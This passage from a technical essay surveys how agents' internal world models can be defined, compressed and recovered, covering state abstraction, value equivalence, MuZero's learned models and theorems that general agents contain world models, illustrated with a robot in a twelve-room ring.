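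Rosas and colleagues call a model predictive if its state contains only information from the past. They prove that each interface has exactly one smallest predictive model, the ε-transducer, which merges two histories if they give the same probabilities of outcomes for every later sequence of actions. Merging equivalent states in any predictive model produces the ε-transducer. So if two agents with the same interface both predict perfectly and remember nothing unnecessary, their models have the same structure, even if they explain what they see in completely different terms.

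No such result holds for simulators in general. Merging removes only states that behave identically, so it may stop at different models depending on where it started. Suppose state C always behaves like an even mixture of states A and B. C is unnecessary, since the simulator could go to A or B at random instead, but bisimulation would keep all three. In other cases the mixture needs negative weights. If we allow negative "probabilities", a known procedure always finds a minimal machine, which gives the right probabilities for outcomes. But nothing can happen with a probability of −0.2, so nobody can run through the machine's states one after another, and a tester can no longer interpret it.

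To show how much smaller a model can be than the system it models, Rosas and colleagues describe a robot with a deck of thirteen cards. The robot can move the top card to the back or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. The deck has 13!, or about 6.2 billion, possible orders. They say that the robot needs to remember only how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² = 169 states. But the counts are enough only until the first card comes round again. After that, the robot can predict every colour if it remembers the order of the colours, which the counts don't record. Remembering the order takes at most 16,382 states, still far fewer than 6.2 billion.

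A simulation can be smaller still if the agent has limited abilities. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, considers controllers with at most m memory states that act for T steps. Two histories of the same length can be merged if every such controller would get the same probabilities of later observations after both. Nixon proves that the smallest resulting model is unique. For example, a deterministic controller with one memory state and no clock can only repeat the same move, so a simulation built for it can leave out anything that would appear only after a change of direction.

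Nixon also allows merging histories whose later observations differ slightly, by at most ε on a suitable scale. For any of the controllers, this changes the total expected reward by at most L × T × ε, where L measures how sensitive the reward is to differences in observations. The bound doesn't help when the reward depends on something hidden. In Tiger, a standard test problem, the agent must open one of two doors, and the heavy penalty for a wrong choice depends on where the tiger is, not on what the agent has observed.

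The exact methods also keep every difference that could show up in an agent's observations, even differences that don't matter to any of its goals. A robot that only has to reach the charger doesn't need the lamps in the 540,696-state model, but we have to specify that goal before we can leave them out.

### Information that an agent can use

Causal states count memory but not the work of extracting an answer from it. The standard theory of information has the same gap. According to that theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted one, because someone with unlimited time could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the observer to a set V of permitted predictors. The usable information that X gives about Y is

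I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest achievable without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

The robot that logs its moves without adding them up shows the difference. Suppose its log contains the starting room, which is equally likely to be any of the twelve, followed by ten random moves. An observer who can add gets log₂ 12 (about 3.58) bits of information about the present room from either the log or a register. An observer who can read only one entry still gets 3.58 bits from the register, but at most 0.24 bits from the log, by reading the starting room and guessing that the robot is still nearby.

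Adding up the log therefore creates usable information, although in Shannon's theory processing data cannot increase the information they contain about something else. One variable can also contain more usable information about a second than the second contains about the first, because some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Some methods for identifying which of two variables causes the other rely on a similar asymmetry.

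The choice of V raises the same problem as the choice of interpretation maps. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which uses the measure to compare representations, notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about something in such a non-linear form that a given predictor can use little of it. If the question is whether an *agent* has a model, V should contain what the rest of the agent can compute, because a researcher's most powerful decoder may find information that the agent has no way to use. Limiting V also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information reliably from a limited sample if V is simple enough, whereas Shannon information is hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions.

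Finzi and colleagues add a time limit to minimum description length. Among all programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimizes its own length plus the expected length of the data given the program. They call the program's length the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can learn. They call the expected length of the data given the program the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

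Suppose the ring's lamps follow a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a secret number into a long sequence that looks random. An observer with unlimited time could predict the lamps by trying every possible secret number. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length, the output of a secure generator has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. (Cryptographers believe that such generators exist, but no one has proved it.) The best model such an observer can have of the lamps is a coin toss, even though the lamps follow a short rule.

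### Speed, and worlds without shortcuts

Craik thought that a model should be faster than its original. An agent does need its model's prediction before it has to act, as when an organism is trying to avoid a danger. But chemists can wait for their results, and they call computer simulations of proteins models even though the simulations run far more slowly than real proteins move.

The time an agent needs also depends on how it uses its model. Suppose the robot takes ten seconds for each move and a millisecond for each lookup in its 36-entry table. It can try out a ten-step plan in the model in a hundredth of a second, while carrying it out would take a hundred seconds. But trying all 59,049 ten-step plans from its current room takes 590,490 lookups, or almost ten minutes. If the robot instead works backwards from the destination to find the best move for each room and each number of remaining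 steps, it needs 12 × 3 × 10 = 360 lookups, or about a third of a second.

Such savings seem impossible in some worlds. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, under three rules.

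- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour. After 48 steps the pattern has simply moved 48 places, and the networks soon learned to predict it.
- Under rule 30, a cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour only if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, and otherwise copies the left neighbour. The networks made no progress at all.
- Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide in partly predictable ways. The networks improved slowly and kept improving with more computation.

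All three rules are equally short, so the length of a world's rule says little about how hard the world is to predict.

Another experiment with rule 54 shows a tradeoff between program length and running time. One network had to predict the final state directly, while another could write out the states in between. With little computation, the direct network did better. Finzi and colleagues think it learned a growing collection of moving patterns and their collisions, a long program that saves steps. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the other network suddenly overtook it, and the length of the best program fell sharply. The researchers think this network had probably learned the short rule and was applying it one step at a time. Both networks arguably had a model of the same world, though the direct network's model was longer and faster to run.

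An agent in a world like rule 30 could know the exact rule and still be unable to predict far ahead. Its model would be compact and causally exact, and the agent could work out how changing one cell would affect the next step. But if the agent computed no faster than its world changed, it couldn't finish a prediction before the predicted state occurred. It could then use models only to answer easier questions. For example, an observer with limited resources can't predict the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead, but can still learn how often the system visits each region of its possible states.

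## Which distinctions must a model keep for the agent's tasks?

An agent that cannot predict everything has to choose what to predict, and a sensible choice depends on its tasks. A robot that only has to recharge can ignore the lamps in the twelve-room ring, although it sees them all the time. To find out what else it can ignore, we have to assign rewards to its behaviour. Every step uses one unit of energy, which we count as a reward of −1, except that staying in room 0, next to the charger, uses none and has a reward of 0. A transition function together with a rule for rewards is a Markov decision process. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on. For a robot that always takes the shortest route, the value of a room is minus its distance from the charger, so rooms 3 and 9 both have a value of −3.

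### From the full dynamics to the best action

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the many known ways of merging states into five types, according to what they preserve. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates these types.

The finest type preserves rewards and transitions. It is the bisimulation that Rosas and colleagues used to shrink simulators, except that merged states must have the same rewards instead of the same observations. The lamps affect neither the robot's rewards nor its movements, so this type ignores them. The twelve rooms stay separate because each is a different number of clockwise steps from the charger.

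The coarser types preserve only values or best actions. To show how they differ, we add a turntable and a dial to the ring. On some days, the turntable, which is in room 6, faces the robot the wrong way, so that its clockwise command takes it to room 5 and its anticlockwise command to room 7. The dial is useless and has ten settings. The robot can turn it instead of moving, at a penalty of one to ten units depending on the setting. Walsh and colleagues use a similar device in their example. Without the lamps, there are now 12 × 2 × 10 = 240 states.

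| What the merging preserves | Turntable | Dial | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | kept | kept | 240 |
| Value of every action under every policy | kept | kept | 240 |
| Value of every action, if the robot then acts optimally | dropped | kept | 120 |
| Best action and its value | dropped | dropped | 12 |
| Best action | dropped | dropped | 3 |

The third type drops the turntable because rooms 5 and 7 are both five steps from the charger, so confusing them doesn't affect an optimal robot's performance. It keeps the dial because the penalty for turning it depends on the setting. The fourth type drops the dial too, because turning it is never the best action.

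The last row has three classes because the charger policy has three instructions: stay in room 0, go anticlockwise in rooms 1 to 6, and go clockwise in rooms 7 to 11. A robot that knows only its class can choose the right action, but it cannot always predict its next class. Going anticlockwise from room 1 takes it to room 0, which is in the "stay" class, while going anticlockwise from room 2 takes it to room 1, which is in the same class as room 2.

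According to Walsh and colleagues, an optimal plan in the merged model is also optimal in the original for the first four types, but not always for the fifth. Suppose the robot in the plain ring can also call an engineer, who carries it to the charger at a cost of 3.5 units. The robot should walk if it is at most three steps away and call otherwise. Rooms 1, 2 and 3 then share a class, and the merged model needs a single probability that an anticlockwise step from this class reaches the charger. If nine tenths of the recorded steps from the class started in room 2 or 3, the estimate is one in ten. Walking then appears to cost ten units on average, so the optimal plan in the merged model is to call the engineer even from room 1.

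### Merging mirror images

Rooms 3 and 9 are mirror images, since going clockwise in one has the same effect on the distance to the charger as going anticlockwise in the other. Bisimulation keeps them apart because it compares the same action in both. A homomorphism of decision processes can rename the actions as well. It consists of a map f on states and, for each state s, a map g_s on actions, such that

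R(s, a) = R′(f(s), g_s(a)) and

P(next state is in class c | s, a) = P′(c | f(s), g_s(a)).

Here R and P are the rewards and transition probabilities of the original, and R′ and P′ are those of the small model. In the ring, f gives the distance to the charger, and g_s renames the moves "towards" and "away". This leaves seven classes, one for each distance from 0 to 6. The table of results shrinks from 36 entries to 19, because both moves from room 6 lead towards the charger and both moves from room 0 lead away.

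Each of these seven classes is enough to predict the next one. But a robot that knew only that it was three rooms from the charger couldn't act on the prediction, because it wouldn't know whether "towards" meant clockwise. Folding shortens the table, but the robot still has to track which side of the charger it is on.

The folding also works only for one destination and the room opposite it. If the robot has to go to room 4, rooms 3 and 9 are one and five steps away, so they can't share a class. If any room can be the destination, the model must keep all twelve classes, for the same reason as in Wentworth's setting. Grouping the rooms by their remainder mod 4 fails even for the charger, because it merges room 0 with rooms 4 and 8.

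Real environments rarely allow exact merging. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) note that an environment may have no two identical situations, so in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* they study how to merge states that are nearly identical.

### Value equivalence

If a model is allowed to be slightly wrong, it matters which variables it gets wrong. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a small grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal while irrelevant objects and colours change around it. They added noise to a perfect model, sometimes to the relevant variables and sometimes to the others. Two models differed by only 1 percent in total prediction error, but the agent succeeded in 97 percent of its attempts with one and 37 percent with the other. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only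 −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for error on the relevant variables.

This result follows partly from the design, because the planner scored predicted states only by their relevant variables. But when the task changed so that a previously irrelevant colour determined which goal counted, the ranking of models with the same total error reversed.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a standard for learning models. Many planning methods repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which scores a state by looking one step ahead:

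(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)].

The function v gives each state a provisional score, π is the policy that picks the action a, s′ is the next state, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

In the ring, let v be minus the distance to the charger. Going clockwise from room 3 leads to room 4, where v is −4. A model in which this move leads to room 8 gives the same update, because room 8 is also four steps from the charger. So does a model in which the move leads to room 3 or room 5 with equal probability, because −3 and −5 average −4. A planner that uses only this v can't distinguish either model from the true one.

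Adding functions rules out more models. If we add the distance to room 2, the model that leads to room 8 fails, because room 8 is six steps from room 2 and room 4 is two. The random model still passes, because rooms 3 and 5 are one and three steps from room 2, which averages to two. It fails once we add the distance to room 4, because that distance averages zero only if the robot always arrives in room 4. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models keeps shrinking as we add policies and functions, until only the true model is left.

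"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" argues that an agent with limited capacity should learn a value-equivalent model, one suited to the policies and functions it will use. The usual approach is to learn a model that maximizes the probability of the observed transitions. The paper compares the two approaches in a grid of four rooms, a game of catch and a pole-balancing task. Value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity.

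### What MuZero's model gets wrong

The best-known program of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given a simulator of the games. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's three learned parts. The first turns an observation into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state, estimates its value and outputs a policy. MuZero uses all three to search a tree of possible futures before each move.

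In training, MuZero starts from a recorded situation and runs its model for several steps with the recorded actions. The loss compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with the real rewards and with targets from the tree search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transition rule has no target of its own. The hidden state after a move can be anything that leads to the right predictions of all three.

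He et al. tested how well such models evaluate policies. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Even for the agents' own policies, the models' errors grew with each step they predicted ahead, so the models were not fully value equivalent. The errors were larger for sequences of actions that the agents were unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how far planning can improve a policy.

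He and colleagues then removed the learned policy's guidance from the search and replaced the learned value estimates with simulated play. With the learned model, this search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than a search with the true dynamics. They conclude that the learned policy normally keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

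The model still helps. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested versions of MuZero on eight tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0 percent and full MuZero scores 100 percent. A version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7 percent. Deeper search raised this to 68.5 percent when used only to compute training targets, and to 66.7 percent when used only to choose actions during training. But planning alone was not enough for strong performance in unfamiliar mazes.

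In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the decoded boards stayed roughly right over long predictions. In three Atari games, the decoded pictures became unreliable beyond the five steps used in training. More search kept improving play in the two board games, but thousands of simulated moves made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

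The search in Gomoku also explored moves after the game had ended. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurred, but the predicted values still indicated the correct winner for up to ten further moves.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem with MuZero's kind of training, which arises in random environments. Suppose a slippery floor takes the robot to room 1 or room 5 with equal probability, so the value of its next room is −1 or −5. The loss is the squared difference between the value of a prediction sampled from the model and the value of the real outcome. A model with the correct probabilities has an average loss of 8, while a model that always predicts room 3 has an average loss of 4. Training therefore favours a model that predicts a room the robot never reaches.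 Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the variance of the model's predicted values. They also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a model without randomness can give the right average value one step ahead in a random environment, as the model that always predicts room 3 does here.

### How much of the environment to learn

An agent that has to learn its environment could also settle for a model that is only approximately value equivalent, if it is easier to learn. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, treat this choice as a problem of lossy compression. Let M be the true environment, which the agent doesn't know, and let M̃ be a simplified version. Rate-distortion theory asks how much information about M the agent needs if M̃ may be wrong by a certain amount:

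R(D) = min I(M; M̃), subject to E[d(M, M̃)] ≤ D.

I(M; M̃) is the information in bits that the simplified model contains about the true one, and the distortion d measures how much the two models' value updates differ. I(M; M̃) therefore measures how much the agent must learn, but not how much memory or time it needs to run the simplified model.

Suppose the robot enters a new ring without knowing which room has the charger or whether each floor is carpeted or tiled. A complete description takes log₂ 12 + 12, or about 15.6 bits. If carpets don't affect its movements, the robot needs only the 3.6 bits that locate the charger. If its distance estimates are allowed to be off by one step, two bits are enough. They identify one of four blocks of three neighbouring rooms, and the robot can assume the charger is in the block's middle room.

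In their proof, Arumugam and Van Roy show that one part of the reward lost through such simplification is at most H√D for tasks that last H steps. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) explains how to calculate the curve R(D). The slope at each point gives the number of extra bits needed for a small reduction in the distortion D. The theory doesn't determine which point to use, so someone still has to decide how much reward a bit is worth.

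### Content that depends on use

Philosophers arrived at a similar idea by asking why an inner state stands for one thing and not another. In her 1984 book, Ruth Millikan starts with whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. The consumers of a honeybee's dance are the other bees, which fly off in the direction it indicates. They evolved to respond this way because the flight led to nectar when the dance matched the nectar's position, so the dance represents where the nectar is. The dance can also be wrong, as when bees follow it and find no nectar.

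Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) extends this approach to brains and machines. A system has a task function if it reliably produces some outcome and evolution, learning, design or the system's own survival helps explain why it does so. A state's content is the condition whose correlation or correspondence with the state explains how the system performs this function.

Shea gives the example of place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the connections between the cells correspond to the layout of the rat's surroundings. This correspondence helps determine what the cells represent if the rat relies on it, for example by activating a sequence of cells to choose a route before setting off. By this standard, a register that tracks the robot's position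 but isn't connected to anything represents nothing.

The task also limits how precise the content can be. If the robot only follows the charger policy, "3" and "5" in its register lead to the same action, so its success gives us little reason to say that "3" stands for room 3 rather than "somewhere in rooms 1 to 6". But if any room can be its destination, only the precise reading explains its continued success.

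Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a test that doesn't require a specified task. They define a system's viability as how well it maintains its own existence, measured by how low the entropy of its state stays. They then compare its actual viability with what it would be if they scrambled its correlations with its environment. Semantic information is the part of the correlation that contributes to viability.

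Suppose the robot has enough battery for six moves and can feel when it reaches the charger. It stores its room number and the state of the room's lamp, about 4.6 bits in all, and then someone covers the room numbers. Scrambling its memory of the lamp doesn't affect whether it reaches the charger. If we replace the stored room number with a random one, the robot fails to reach the charger nearly half the time. But if we shuffle the stored numbers only within 1 to 5 and within 7 to 11, it still goes the right way. Less than one of its 4.6 bits therefore helps it stay charged. Thobani's rock loses nothing when we scramble its correlation with the waves, because no later wave affects it.

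None of these accounts requires prediction, since the robot in this example uses its memory only to choose a direction.

### Models fitted to reward

One can object that a model fitted to reward alone is not a model of the world. In the ring, a model in which a step from room 3 leads to room 8 gets every value right when the goal is the charger, but it is wrong about where that step leads. Such errors matter when the goal changes. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) argues that tying a representation to one objective limits its use for new tasks, while an agent that learns the dynamics separately can reuse them.

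In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested how large the gap can be in trained systems. They had a model predict its own hidden states several steps ahead, then compared these with the hidden states it formed from what actually happened. These are the two routes of a homomorphism, and a score of 100 percent means they agree. Leaving something out doesn't lower a model's score, because the test uses the model's own states.

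One of the systems, TD-MPC2, learns values in much the same way as MuZero. On a cart-and-pole task, a version given one camera image and the true velocities got a reward of 865, close to the 878 for a version given the exact physical state. But it scored only 5 percent on predictions 30 steps ahead, while the other version scored 83.4 percent. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that predict reward, value and policy, and planned with the dynamics alone, the camera-based agents did much worse on this task and on a pendulum task, because the removed parts had been compensating for the poor dynamics.

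DreamerV3 also combined high rewards with poor predictions, even though it also learns to reconstruct its observations, so fitting to reward isn't the only cause. A third system, LeWM, learned from camera images without any reward. It scored 96.7 percent for predictions ten steps ahead, but its reward on the cart-and-pole task was only 151. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples from three simple environments and don't claim that they apply to all such models.

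The number of different things a model has to predict also affects which distinctions it keeps. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained a network similar to DreamerV3 in an environment with four task-relevant quantities and a distracting signal that dominated the images. After training on a single value, the network's hidden state accounted for 10 percent of the variation in the four quantities, compared with 76.5 percent after training on all four. As Vakalis increased the number of independent targets from one to four, the number of quantities that could be read from the network also rose from one to four, even when the targets were values. This result fits the theorem by Grimm and colleagues, in which each new function rules out more wrong models. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) similarly finds that training on diverse rewards implicitly encodes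 the dynamics.

The objection is therefore right about models that only need to give the correct values for one goal, but it doesn't apply to everything fitted to a single goal. The seven-class model of the ring contains only distances to the charger and would be useless for reaching room 4. But it gives the correct next distance for every move, which the three-class policy does not. It also makes no false predictions about which room comes next, unlike the model that jumps to room 8.

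## Does success at many tasks prove that an agent has a model?

A robot that only has to reach the charger can use a model that predicts the wrong room, but each additional goal rules out some of the wrong models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well at enough goals, anyone who can ask it what it would do can calculate the transition function of its environment from the answers, without looking inside the agent. If the proof applies to real agents, their success shows that they have information about the results of their actions. The Good Regulator Theorem could not show this.

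### Goals with many steps

The environment in the proof has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, though it may need many tries. It chooses its actions without randomness, based on the goal it is given and everything that has happened so far.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, looking for the engineer is the better choice.

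An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72 percent of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 80 percent of the time.

Success at ordinary tasks would not be enough for the proof. A robot that always goes clockwise around the twelve-room ring achieves every goal of the form "visit room 7, then room 2, then room 10", because these goals have no deadline. We can't learn from its choices where the other moves lead. The proof therefore uses goals that require the agent to commit to a prediction before it starts.

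### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose the doorway between rooms 3 and 4 is slippery. When the robot tries to go clockwise from room 3, it reaches room 4 with probability 0.7 and otherwise slides back. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

- go clockwise now, and later, in ten attempts at the doorway, get through at most k times; or
- go anticlockwise now, and later, in ten attempts at the doorway, get through more than k times.

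The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed. It has unlimited time and can always get back to room 3 for the next attempt, so its route makes no difference. All it can do is use its first move to choose the likelier alternative.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | anticlockwise |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | anticlockwise |
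| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | clockwise |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | clockwise |

An optimal robot changes its first move when k reaches 7, the median number of successes, so we estimate the probability as 7/10. We only have to ask for the first move, so the robot never has to make the ten attempts. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 might change its move one row too late, because betting on more than 7 successes still gives it just over 60 percent of the best possible chance. Our estimate would then be 0.8. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can't make any wrong choices in this table.

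Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model doesn't help here. The robot can check which room it is in at any time, but it can't see how often an untried move succeeds. If it could practise at the doorway before choosing, it could start without any information about the doorway.

The general proof works the same way. Let X be the number of successes in N attempts, P the probability of success, and k\* the value of k at which the agent switches to "at most k". Since the agent makes this choice with a failure rate of δ, the chance that X ≤ k\* must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). The agent made the opposite choice at k\* − 1, so the chance that X ≥ k\* has the same lower bound. For δ = 0.1, both chances are at least 0.47, which puts k\* near the middle of the distribution.

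To say how near, Richens and colleagues use a version of Chebyshev's inequality, by which the chance of a result t or more standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²). It follows that k\* is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the mean, NP. The standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)). Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the opening move uses one, so N = (n − 1)/2. Dividing k\* by N gives an estimate P̂ with

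|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. For P = 0.5, these are the largest possible errors:

| Failure rate | Depth 51 | Depth 501 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 |

An agent must reveal accurate transition probabilities if its goals are deep enough, even if it usually fails where a perfect agent would succeed. But the bound on the error is weak for rare transitions. With P = 0.01, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound allows an error of up to 0.021, about twice the probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent may not have to learn about unlikely transitions.

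When a result is certain or impossible, the error is zero. One attempt per question is therefore enough in the ordinary ring, where the effect of every move on position is certain. But if goals could specify all twelve lamps, each pattern would follow with probability 1/4,096, and goals would need about 9,100 sub-goals for the bound to be tight enough to distinguish that probability from zero.

### Agents with only immediate goals

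The bound is useless for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues show that a better proof couldn't fix this for agents whose goals concern only the next state. For each set of target states, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely it is. Suppose the robot's next room doesn't depend on its action. Every choice is then optimal, whether the chance of reaching room 4 is 1 percent or 99 percent, so no procedure can recover that chance from the robot's choices.

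The theorem still allows such an agent to know something. If the robot goes clockwise whenever it has to be in room 4 at the next step, its choice shows that no other move is more likely to take it there. But such comparisons are not a transition function, and the robot couldn't use them to calculate the chance of completing a long plan.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, which compares the chance of many successes in a row with the chance of a certain number of failures in a row. Their environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with at most five possible results for each action in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and measured the average error in the recovered probabilities.

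| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked well when their average failure rate was low.

However, these agents already had explicit models. Each one estimated the transition function from its training steps and used the estimate to work out its answers. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that engineers built in, but not that an agent trained without a built-in model acquires one. Errors in the agents' models may also explain why goals deeper than 50 hardly helped. After 10,000 steps, an agent had tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and estimates from 100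 trials are typically wrong by about 0.03. Most of the remaining error was therefore probably in the agents' own models. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts consistently with a mistaken model, their procedure returns the mistaken model.

### Agents that randomize or cannot see

An agent could try choosing its first move at random instead of learning the transition probabilities. If it tosses a fair coin, it picks the better alternative half the time, so its chance of success is always at least half the best possible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) therefore assumes a failure rate below one half. It proves that randomizing agents with such a rate still reveal the transition probabilities, though less accurately. For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 501, the largest possible error rises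 from 0.033 to 0.046.

Cifuentes also shows that the result holds if the agent can't see the environment's state. A robot without sensors wouldn't know when it was in room 3, but if it moves at random for long enough, it will still make its ten attempts at the doorway, and each will succeed with the same probability as before. Only its first move has to depend on what it knows, and it can achieve the goal without finding out that it has.

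The result depends on how we state the goals. Cifuentes's goals refer to the true states, including those the agent can't observe. If they referred only to observations, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know anything about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the goals penalized the agent for taking a long time, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

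Another of Cifuentes's theorems needs much simpler goals. In the formal language that Richens and colleagues use, a goal such as "at most k successes in 25 attempts" has to list every acceptable order of successes and failures. Together with its alternative, "more than k successes", it contains 2^25, or about 34 million, sequences. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, each an unbroken run of successes or failures. Suppose the robot at the slippery doorway would rather bet on two failures in a row than on ten successes in a row, but would choose the ten successes over three failures in a row. If its choices are optimal, the probability of a failure must be between about 0.25 and 0.30. For agents that don't randomize, the error of this method shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, rather than 1/√n.

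A guarantee for every goal is still a strong assumption. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the average failure rate over a set of test goals is low, and it allows agents to randomize. Under this weaker assumption, deeper goals no longer remove all of the error. An agent with an average failure rate of 2 percent might be badly wrong about a few transitions, and asking it about longer series of attempts wouldn't correct this.

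When states are hidden, Nayebi asks for bets on future observations. The agent chooses between a bet on an outcome and a lottery with known odds. If it switches to the lottery when the odds rise above 80 percent, it reveals that it puts the outcome's probability at 80 percent. A single bet on each outcome would reveal less, because an agent would bet on success whether the probability was 0.6 or 0.9. Low regret on these tests also requires memory, for much the same reason as in Wentworth's setting. The agent must distinguish histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, when one side of each bet is clearly more likely to win.

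### How much a single policy reveals

Most agents that people build or study have one objective, not thousands of diagnostic goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much information an optimal policy for one reward function provides about the environment. They imagine an observer who knows the reward for each state but considers every transition function equally likely. If there are S states and A actions, learning the optimal policy gives this observer exactly S log₂ A bits. For the ring, which has twelve rooms and three actions, that is 12 log₂ 3, or about 19 bits.

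The proof relies on symmetry. If an environment has one optimal policy and we swap the effects of two actions in some state, the policy that also swaps those actions there becomes optimal. Each of the 3^12 = 531,441 policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Environments with ties for the best policy have a total share of zero, provided that at least two states have different rewards. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to one of 531,441 equal parts, which provides about 19 bits of information about the environment. This number is the same for every reward function that meets this condition, whether the agent maximizes its average reward, a discounted sum or, with minor exceptions, the total over a fixed period.

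Nineteen bits is very little, since a transition function for twelve rooms and three actions has 396 independent probabilities. The charger policy is a table of twelve choices among three actions, and nineteen bits is the most such a table can hold. The table predicts nothing, so the result shows only that a policy contains information about the world. The amount of information also depends on the observer, since someone who already knew how the ring worked would learn nothing about it from the policy.

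Harwood and colleagues restrict their theorem to policies that are exactly optimal and use neither memory nor randomness. They say the goals in the proof by Richens and colleagues feel unnatural, and they regard reward as more natural. But one natural goal reveals only a small part of the transition function. To recover the rest, we need answers about many more goals.

### Coping with a changed environment

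All these results concern an environment whose rules stay the same. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to do well after someone changes the environment. They describe the environment with a causal network, which gives the direct causes of each variable and its probabilities given those causes. The agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some of the variables, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment.

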